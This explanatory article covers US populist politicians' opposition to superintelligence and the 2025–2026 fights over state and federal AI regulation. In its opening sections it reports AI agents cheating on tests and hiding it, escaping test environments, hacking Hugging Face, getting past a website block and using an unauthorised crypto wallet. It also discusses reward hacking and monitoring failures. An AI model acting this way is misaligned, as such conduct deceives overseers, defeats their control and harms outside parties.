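# Populist politicians and opposition to superintelligence in the United States

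## Background: superintelligence, frontier limits and American populism

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several American companies are trying to build it. Since 2025, politicians and commentators on both the left and the right have argued that the government should restrain these companies. The best known are Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon. All three have older quarrels with the technology industry over jobs, children and the wealth of its owners, and they usually present the danger of superintelligence as part of those quarrels.

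Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020 as a democratic socialist. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have written a bill to ban superintelligence. Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is a religious conservative who has attacked large technology companies for years. His AI bills deal with children, jobs and the testing of advanced systems. Bannon was Donald Trump's White House chief strategist in 2017. He now holds no office and campaigns through his show, *War Room*.

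### Superintelligence and loss of control

The demand for a ban reached a wide public on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a short statement on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Bannon among the signers, along with Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system better than the average programmer or lawyer but worse than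 the best would not meet this definition. Bills in Congress use other thresholds, which affects which systems a ban would cover.

The signers' first condition reflects a fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this more strictly, as a system operating outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". This could happen if people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, or if a system actively undermines the measures meant to contain it.

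Neither route requires the AI to be malicious. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding attempts that score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and another AI model often does the scoring. If that grader misses a case of cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed the 2025 statement, has suggested that such rewards were behind the best-known AI incident of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Researchers call the result misalignment, meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or takes actions that its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted.

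Researchers who want limits also argue that safeguards are falling behind. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI systems are gaining ability faster than anyone is improving the tools to monitor or control them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). One of those tools is reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Hobbhahn said that the year before, researchers had seen one OpenAI model produce reasoning that humans could not fully understand. He also thought that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. That would open the way to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one, with fewer people checking each step. If this produced a system that could outwit everyone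 trying to correct it, nobody would get a second chance to make it safe, so the safeguards would have to be in place first.

This has led to demands for frontier limits. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time, and a frontier limit is a binding rule that stops, pauses or sets conditions on building or releasing them. Such limits include outright bans and requirements that a company obtain a license before it trains a more powerful model. The difference between a ban and a conditional limit can be smaller than it sounds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

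Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed. In Congress, the usual objection to limits concerns China. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, said at the September hearing that an American pause would not bring a Chinese one. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so severely. Gallego may well be right about agents inside China, but that leaves open whether Beijing would slow its own frontier research.

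### The agent incidents of 2026

The subject was hypothetical for most of Congress until July 21, 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in what it had considered a highly isolated environment. The models got out onto the internet and targeted Hugging Face for information they needed to complete a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

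Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the September hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. Painter said the break-in grew out of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on the tests, which they then spent days trying to conceal. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also admitted in July that its agents had escaped from tests. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that these agents reportedly entered the networks of three companies.

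OpenAI released six more cases in September under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and by October 16 its public list had reached 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had never given it.

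The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on the institute's own loss-of-control scale. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 5 as the point where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is national in scale. The Singapore researchers likewise found evidence of particular abilities that could undermine control, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The long delays in detection are perhaps more troubling than the break-ins, because operators cannot stop what they have not noticed, and OpenAI took months to notice much of what happened.

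Some observers suspected a sales pitch. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, remarked that investors hear OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That suspicion is reasonable for the July announcement but fits later events poorly, because a company gains little by admitting that it overlooked misconduct for months. Two independent research firms also published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, since no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate.

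Within days, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). In August, Casar and a colleague led 29 House Democrats in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Hawley opened a Senate inquiry with a letter to Altman on September 9. He chaired the hearing three weeks later. Among the leaders of Hawley's party, however, President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

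### Populism and the common culprit

Scholars use "populist" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who often mean little more than crude or crowd-pleasing. In *The Populist Zeitgeist*, the political scientist Cas Mudde (2004) defined populism as an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde called it "thin-centred" because it contains few core ideas. Populists have to borrow the rest of their program from another ideology, such as socialism or nationalism, which is how Sanders and Hawley can share an enemy while disagreeing about most of what government should do. Both kinds of populism have existed in American politics since the People's Party of the late nineteenth century.

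Mudde also sees populism as more about morals than programs. In his account, populists consider their opponents evil and believe that compromising with them corrupts. Few American senators fit that description all the time, because their work requires bargaining. A looser definition suits them better, in which populism is politics that sets a wronged people against a self-serving elite and can be combined with left-wing or right-wing programs.

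In *Populism*, the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau explained how people with different complaints come to see themselves as one people. He began with residents who ask city hall for a bus route. If they get it, the matter ends there. If city hall refuses, and also turns down their neighbors' requests about water, housing and schools, the residents start to feel some solidarity, even though their demands have nothing in common except the refusal. Laclau called the result a chain of equivalences. It holds together only if people can name an enemy, and in time one demand or slogan comes to stand for all the others. In his later lecture *Populism in Europe*, Mudde thought the difference between the two approaches was often much smaller in empirical studies than in the theoretical literature.

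AI fits Laclau's pattern well. A mother wants a company to answer for what its chatbot told her son, a call-center worker wants protection from the software that is taking over the job, and a computer scientist wants nobody to train a system that might kill everyone. They need different things from different parts of the government. But a single company may run the chatbot, sell the software and train the frontier model, so all three can blame the same executives. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt blamed big tech companies when he signed the 2025 statement, saying that by "superintelligence" they mean AI that will "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". Fusion is a useful name for presenting grievances about work, family or Big Tech and the danger of superintelligence as one cause with one culprit.

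The same companies may be responsible for both chatbot harms and extinction risk, but the evidence and remedies differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early and mixed results on companion chatbots. Some studies linked heavy use to loneliness, while others found that it relieved loneliness. The case about extinction rests on forecasts and on warning signs such as the July incident. A law that kept every chatbot away from children would not limit which AI systems a company could train.

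Laclau saw weaknesses in such chains of demands that matter for frontier limits. As a chain grows, its slogan becomes less closely tied to any one demand, so "stop Big Tech" can gather millions of supporters but lose its connection with superintelligence. Those in power can also break the chain by granting demands one at a time. Politicians on another side can adopt a movement's language, as the segregationist George Wallace did with the radical language of the New Deal era. Old loyalties can also defeat a movement. Laclau thought that the farmers' populism of the 1890s failed partly because black and white farmers could not unite and because Southern farmers would not leave the Democratic Party.

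### Four tests

To see how to check for these weaknesses, suppose a senator introduces a Families and Workers AI Act. It bans companion chatbots for anyone under 18. It taxes companies that replace employees with AI and puts the money into a fund for the people they lay off. It also forbids any company from training a model more capable than today's best until a federal agency certifies that the company can shut the model down. This training rule takes effect only after the layoff fund has paid its first benefits.

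Only the training rule's text limits frontier development. A company could obey the chatbot ban and pay the tax while building a superintelligence, regardless of what the senator said about extinction when introducing the bill. A testing program is a frontier limit if it bars developers from releasing a model before the government has tested it, but not if officials merely study the model and report to Congress.

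The final clause of this bill makes the limit depend on an unrelated demand being met. Opponents could block money for the layoff fund, and the training rule would then never start, however dangerous the models became. A similar problem can arise with a pause that lifts once companies have compensated their workers, because it could end before anyone knew how to control the systems it covered.

Legislators can also split up a bill. A committee might move the chatbot ban into its own bill, pass that bill unanimously and never schedule a vote on the rest. The senator would then have achieved something for parents but nothing on frontier AI. Committee votes, floor votes, laws and changes in what an agency does are therefore better evidence of progress on each part of a politician's program than press conferences or new cosponsors.

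The last question is what a politician gives up when aims conflict. The Senate majority leader might offer to pass the chatbot ban and the layoff tax if the senator drops the training rule. Accepting would help children and workers, and it would also show where the senator ranks frontier limits. Mudde's pure populist would refuse and might get nothing passed. This question is the hardest to answer from the public record because it requires an actual conflict. Sponsoring a bill with no prospect of a vote requires very little sacrifice, so a senator's priorities can stay hidden until somebody makes an offer.

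## The fight over blocking state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, Republican leaders wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the loudest Republican critic of the idea. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, also a Republican, offered her a compromise that would halve the period and exempt state laws protecting children and recording artists. Blackburn accepted on Sunday, June 29, but backed out the next night. A few hours later, early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

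The provision was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law or policy blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Pre-emption has unusually large effects in AI because Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law. Without state rules, most uses of AI and the training of frontier models would have had no rules written specifically for them.

### How the moratorium entered the budget bill

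Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* traces the idea to the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank that proposed it in 2024. Cruz suggested it at a Senate hearing, and a House committee then added it to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a single set. Many also cited China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the clause would let companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians", according to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*.

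The House passed the bill on May 22 in a party-line vote, PolitiFact reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and then a prominent Trump ally, voted for it without knowing it contained the clause. She admitted this on June 3 and promised to vote against the final bill if the Senate left the clause in. Her threat mattered somewhat because Republicans had only a narrow majority in the House.

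A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without any Democratic votes. But Senate rules require each provision in such a bill to concern the budget. So on June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, released a version that tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state could take a share of the money or regulate AI, but not both. In principle this was weaker than the House clause, since a wealthy state could turn the money down. Steve Bannon complained that conservative states with many rural residents would find it much harder to refuse.

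### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

By late June the moratorium's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* reported that Blackburn was concerned the moratorium would block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to mimic a musician's voice without consent.

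Axios (2025) reported that she and Cruz agreed on June 29 to a five-year moratorium that would let states keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But under the new text, an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

That condition probably cancelled the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published the same night, pointed out that the ELVIS Act deals almost exclusively with AI and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. An old fraud statute would easily meet the condition because it applies to everyone, but state laws written specifically for AI, which were the ones Blackburn wanted to save, would tend to fail it. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to be able to sue, so even a law that qualified for an exemption might spend years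 in court.

On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with close ties to the administration, told Bannon by phone that the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon gave him the first hour of *War Room*. Davis later said that 3,000 viewers had contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. Davis was also urging the White House to stay silent. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Cruz later said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement before the vote. At 8 p.m. Blackburn announced that the provision was unacceptable, and an hour later she and Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, filed an amendment to delete it.

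Fewer senators objected to the moratorium than the final count suggests. With Democrats united against it, its supporters could lose no more than three Republicans and still win. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky were already opposed, Blackburn was the third, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth when she signed on to the amendment. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, the remaining Republicans had little reason to vote for it. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

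Bannon called the result "our Lexington and Concord against AI". Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which later organized the 2025 statement on superintelligence, told Nguyen that events had gone much as Bannon and Davis described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Both accounts could be partly true, because Bannon and Davis supplied most of the visible pressure on the last day, but Blackburn had her own good reason to leave a deal that probably would not have protected the ELVIS Act.

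### What the opponents said

In a 2025 statement from her office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, Sen. Marsha Blackburn said that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should not block state AI laws until it had passed federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a framework for online privacy, but she did not ask for any rule on frontier AI.

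Her allies' reasons were similar. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects 24 statements against the compromise. Seven mention children, and an eighth mentions young people. Unions wrote about jobs and fraud, songwriters about the use of their work and likeness, and civil rights groups about discrimination in housing and credit. None of the 24 mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. Democrats assembled the collection to attack a deal about children and artists, so it is not a neutral sample. Still, anyone who thought fear of superintelligence would sway an undecided senator had good reason to mention it that day.

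Parents whose children had died made personal appeals against the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter that PBS quoted, she called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

State officials mostly defended their own powers. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the 17 governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, rejected the clause in a letter that also endorsed Trump's vision of "American AI dominance". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI and did not want Congress to undo it. "We don't beta-test on our kids," she said. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the states a check on "what may well be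 the most powerful corporations in human history".

Hawley clearly opposed blocking state AI laws, but his reasons are harder to establish. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, remembered him as one of the first lawmakers to say that "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". It is unclear from this remark whether Hawley was thinking of chatbots or human extinction.

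Greene came closest to discussing superintelligence. She called the clause "a violation of state rights" and wanted less federal power, but in a post quoted by Fox News she also said of AI that even the experts "have no idea what it may be capable of". After the vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now," according to The Markup (2025). She argued that the federal government should not stop states from regulating AI for ten years when the technology might change so much. That argument does not require believing that AI will ever escape human control.

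In June, Salon (2025) quoted Bannon calling Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei horsemen of the apocalypse, in an article about right-wing fear of a "singularity", meaning runaway recursive self-improvement. He often returns to that theme in his wider campaign. But when he and Davis needed Republican votes on June 30, they talked about a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for "kids and content creators". Davis also complained about stolen copyrights and the silencing of conservatives.

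Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who came up with the moratorium, attributed the outcome to resentment of the companies, telling AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor". This fits Laclau's account of how people with unrelated demands unite against whoever refuses those demands. Worry about superintelligence motivated some of the organizations involved, including Van Beek's, but they and their allies barely mentioned it in their case to the Senate.

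### The December 2025 order and its exemptions

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws within five months. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language, and UnHerd (2025) described an effort to put it into the annual defense bill. Bannon, Hawley and Paul again opposed it, as did progressive Democrats, and Congress did not enact it.

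Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order created a task force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for grounds on which existing federal law might override state rules, and he asked two of his advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress.

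The order exempts child-safety laws only in Section 8, although news reports often said that it spared them. That section says the draft bill must not propose to pre-empt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state government's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, broadband money and federal grants contain no such exemption. The task force could therefore sue over a chatbot law for children if the attorney general considered it inconsistent with the order's policy, although that would be politically odd.

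The order does not exempt state frontier AI laws, which mainly require disclosure, and two passages seem aimed at them. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The communications regulator must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards.

The exemptions in Section 8 match the grievances that had defeated the moratorium. A bill that followed the order's instructions would leave state child-safety laws alone, and with some wording about musicians it might fully satisfy a senator who had opposed the moratorium for Blackburn's reasons. The same bill could eliminate every state rule on training frontier models. Parents who had kept their own protections would have less reason to call the Senate about the rest, which is how Laclau thought governments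 break up a coalition.

The 2025 compromise didn't test that tactic well. It failed partly because the exemptions were badly drafted, so child-safety groups could truthfully say they were getting nothing. A well-drafted exemption would be harder for them to reject. Some opponents, including the unions and the National Conference of State Legislatures, would have kept fighting anyway, but they had not persuaded Blackburn before.

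### The state frontier laws

Congress has not blocked state AI laws, and three states have passed laws regulating AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

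None of these laws had been enacted when the Senate voted in July 2025. The House's version of the moratorium would have made them unenforceable until 2035. The effect of the Senate's version is less certain, because California or New York might have given up the broadband money and legislated anyway. Either way, the coalition protected rules on frontier AI that most of its members had never mentioned.

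The three laws are mild. A company can keep training larger models if it publishes its framework, reports accidents and submits to audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that those that passed matched existing industry practice.

A skeptic could also say that the July 2025 victory proves little, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Unions, songwriters and Bannon could all push to delete a clause without agreeing on what should replace it, and they needed only four Republican senators. Supporters of a federal limit on frontier AI would have to agree on a text, which would then have to pass the House, usually get 60 votes in the Senate, and receive the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

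The skeptic's case is mostly right, but it understates what happened. The House had already passed a bill containing the moratorium, and the White House and the leaders of both chambers supported it, so delay would not have killed it. Opponents had to win a majority for an amendment. They then kept similar language out of federal law for another 17 months. The skeptic's case is stronger on the laws that followed, because state legislators wrote them and did so cautiously. The coalition has shown that it can defend the states' freedom to act, but not yet that it can get a strict limit enacted.

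### Federal proposals in 2026

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20, 2026. According to Biometric Update, it wanted to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", while letting them keep general laws that protect children and consumers. This closely followed the December order's approach of sparing state laws that protect children but not those that regulate frontier models.

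Colorado weakened its AI law without any new federal statute requiring it to. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination that Trump's order had criticized by name. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the only cause, but they show that attempts at pre-emption can have an effect without succeeding in court. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that other states kept regulating AI. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied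 that the agency has no power to override state AI laws.

The most serious bill was the Great American AI Act, which two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft on June 4. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the bill would still do more harm than good.

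Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption in July, when they introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. It also says that laws protecting minors would stand, so the bill spells out a division that the December order only suggested.

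But the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines to include a model evading its developer's control. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. This power goes well beyond disclosure and audits, and it counts as a frontier limit because it could force a company to stop.

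Someone concerned mainly with superintelligence might therefore accept this pre-emption, but a defender of states' rights would have to reject it. The choice depends largely on who is commerce secretary. Lutnick, who backed the 2025 moratorium to keep politicians from interfering with AI companies, would have been unlikely to halt one. A state law offers some protection if a federal official will not act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to both the pre-emption and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

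The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and has not passed it. As of the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1. The current Congress ends on January 3, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce their bill in a House that Democrats will control.

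In a revised outline published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. That would remove most of the threat to the three frontier laws, but it would also start a new argument over who decides which law is more protective, for instance when a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits.

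## Steve Bannon's campaign and his joint appearance with Sanders

Before the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, Bannon warned Republicans that blocking state AI laws would hurt children and artists. He makes a much broader case to his own audience. A few days after a conservative conference in December 2025, he told the interviewer Jon Stokes that the right's quarrel over Israel was "noise" and that AI was "the central issue of our time". Stokes, who co-founded a company that sells AI writing tools, does not believe that superintelligence is coming. In his account of the conversation, *Silicon Rebellion* (Blaze Media, 2026), he takes some of Bannon's worries seriously and dismisses others.

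### Bannon's case against AI

Much of Bannon's case is about jobs. In May 2025 he predicted that AI would wipe out the entry-level office and technology jobs that people take in their twenties. He later attacked the Trump administration's pledge to invest billions in AI infrastructure, calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and warning of harm to the working class, according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*. Bannon made his name in politics by blaming elites for factory closures, so his listeners are already familiar with this kind of argument.

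The most frightening forecasts come from the companies Bannon attacks. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Stokes said that a chief executive who makes this prediction is also telling investors that he can sell to the world's entire labor market. He thought such predictions were probably wrong for the foreseeable future, but added that his own company had stopped hiring junior programmers. Either way, AI well short of superintelligence could put a great many people out of work, and a ban on superintelligence alone would not save their jobs.

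Bannon also objects to who is making the decisions. He asked Stokes whether "the tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". Fortune (2026) described many *War Room* episodes attacking AI companies over copyright theft and job losses, and Bannon titled one episode "Stopping the AI Oligarchs From Stealing Humanity". On this view, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be intolerable, because it would obey Sam Altman or Elon Musk.

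Bannon's religious objection is to transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology such as brain implants, genetic enhancement or a merger with AI. He told Stokes that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and that "now this is man doing it". Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy strategist, made a similar argument in a 2025 speech, comparing transhumanists to the serpent in Genesis who promised Eve that humans would be as gods. However, she welcomes AI as a tool and says she is not "a complete doomer". Bannon's objection is also nationalist, because he accuses billionaires whom no American elected of wanting to remake humanity.

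When Bannon says "we are summoning the demon", a phrase Musk used in 2014, he means something close to loss of control. Stokes took him to be describing the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two atheist researchers. They argue that an AI could improve itself until it no longer needed people, and would then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Bannon's best argument for a frontier limit is that "you can't unwind this." A government can break up a monopoly or retrain workers years late, though the delay does some harm, but it could not correct a superintelligence that had already escaped.

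Stokes suspected that populists on both sides bring up water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the billionaires, and that Bannon's real aims are spiritual. He complained that Bannon will tell any reporter that AI is draining the aquifers, when data centers account for roughly 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption. Stokes makes his living from AI and can't know what Bannon privately cares about most, but his complaint about water is harder to dismiss. A listener who catches Bannon exaggerating about aquifers has some reason to doubt him about extinction, where the evidence is harder to check.

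Much of the religious side of the argument probably comes from Joe Allen, the program's transhumanism editor. His book *Dark Aeon* (2023), for which Bannon wrote the foreword, treats transhumanism as a rival religion that promises immortality and has a machine as its god. Allen was already appearing on the show before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ABC News, as quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*, said Bannon had for years been one of the few voices on the right attacking unchecked AI. He and Allen therefore held their views before the incidents of 2026. They started from a belief about what human beings are, whereas most AI safety researchers started from an engineering problem.

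Two other conservative broadcasters share parts of this case. Glenn Beck, whose network grew into Blaze Media, has warned about superintelligence for years, but he also promotes his own AI, George, built on the writings of the American founders. Tucker Carlson came to the subject through concern about jobs. In 2018 he said he would ban self-driving trucks to protect the men who drive for a living. In a 2025 interview, Altman told him that customer service workers would lose their jobs to AI, and Carlson pressed Altman on who had chosen ChatGPT's moral rules. Beck is closer to the AI safety researchers than Bannon is, because Beck wants useful tools without superintelligence, while Bannon is hostile to much of the industry.

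### The October 2025 statement

Bannon and Beck both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which set two conditions for lifting the ban it demanded. Scientists would have to agree broadly that companies could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support the project strongly. Other signers included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

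A short preamble explains how such people could sign the same statement. It grants that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists concerns about superintelligence, from economic obsolescence and the loss of liberty and dignity to national security and human extinction. A signer had to share only one of them. This is a careful kind of fusion because it joins a broad set of reasons to one narrow demand. Laclau expected a coalition's slogan to grow vaguer as more groups joined, but here the institute wrote the demand first and let each group bring its own reasons.

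The institute's narrow definition of superintelligence is a drawback for Bannon's listeners, because a company could replace every paralegal and call-center worker in the country without building anything that meets it.

The two conditions also obscure a disagreement about when the ban should end. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence and nearly all of them accepted it, many of the scientists who signed would have little reason to keep the ban. Bannon would still object to billionaires, and he would still object on religious grounds because he would see even a safe machine as usurping God's role. The second condition, public support, would let people with either objection keep opposing an end to the ban, which is probably why they find the statement acceptable.

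The statement had no legal force, and the signers did not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, what a company would have to stop doing, or how violations would be punished. A campaign can gather signatures without answering those questions, but anyone drafting a rule would have to settle them.

### Asking Trump for government approval

In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies wrote to the president asking that the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "We must have mandatory testing and government approval," Bannon told Axios. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public.

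The approval requirement would be a frontier limit, since a company could not release a model the government had refused to approve. But it is much weaker than the prohibition Bannon had endorsed seven months earlier, because a company could still train a superintelligence and would need permission only to deploy it.

In the United States, a company needs a license before it builds a nuclear reactor, but an aircraft maker can build and test a prototype first and needs full certification only before the design carries paying passengers. The letter's demand follows the aviation model, which works because a failed prototype usually endangers only its crew and people on the ground below. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face during a test. A rule that applied only before deployment would not have stopped them, unless officials counted a company's internal use as deployment.

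The letter's examples of danger were help with designing bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. Criminals and terrorists could misuse an AI in all of these ways even if it remained fully under someone's control. The focus on misuse may have been tactical, as a president who doubts stories about runaway machines might still worry about bioweapons. It also led to a demand about the release of models, which is when outsiders get access to them.

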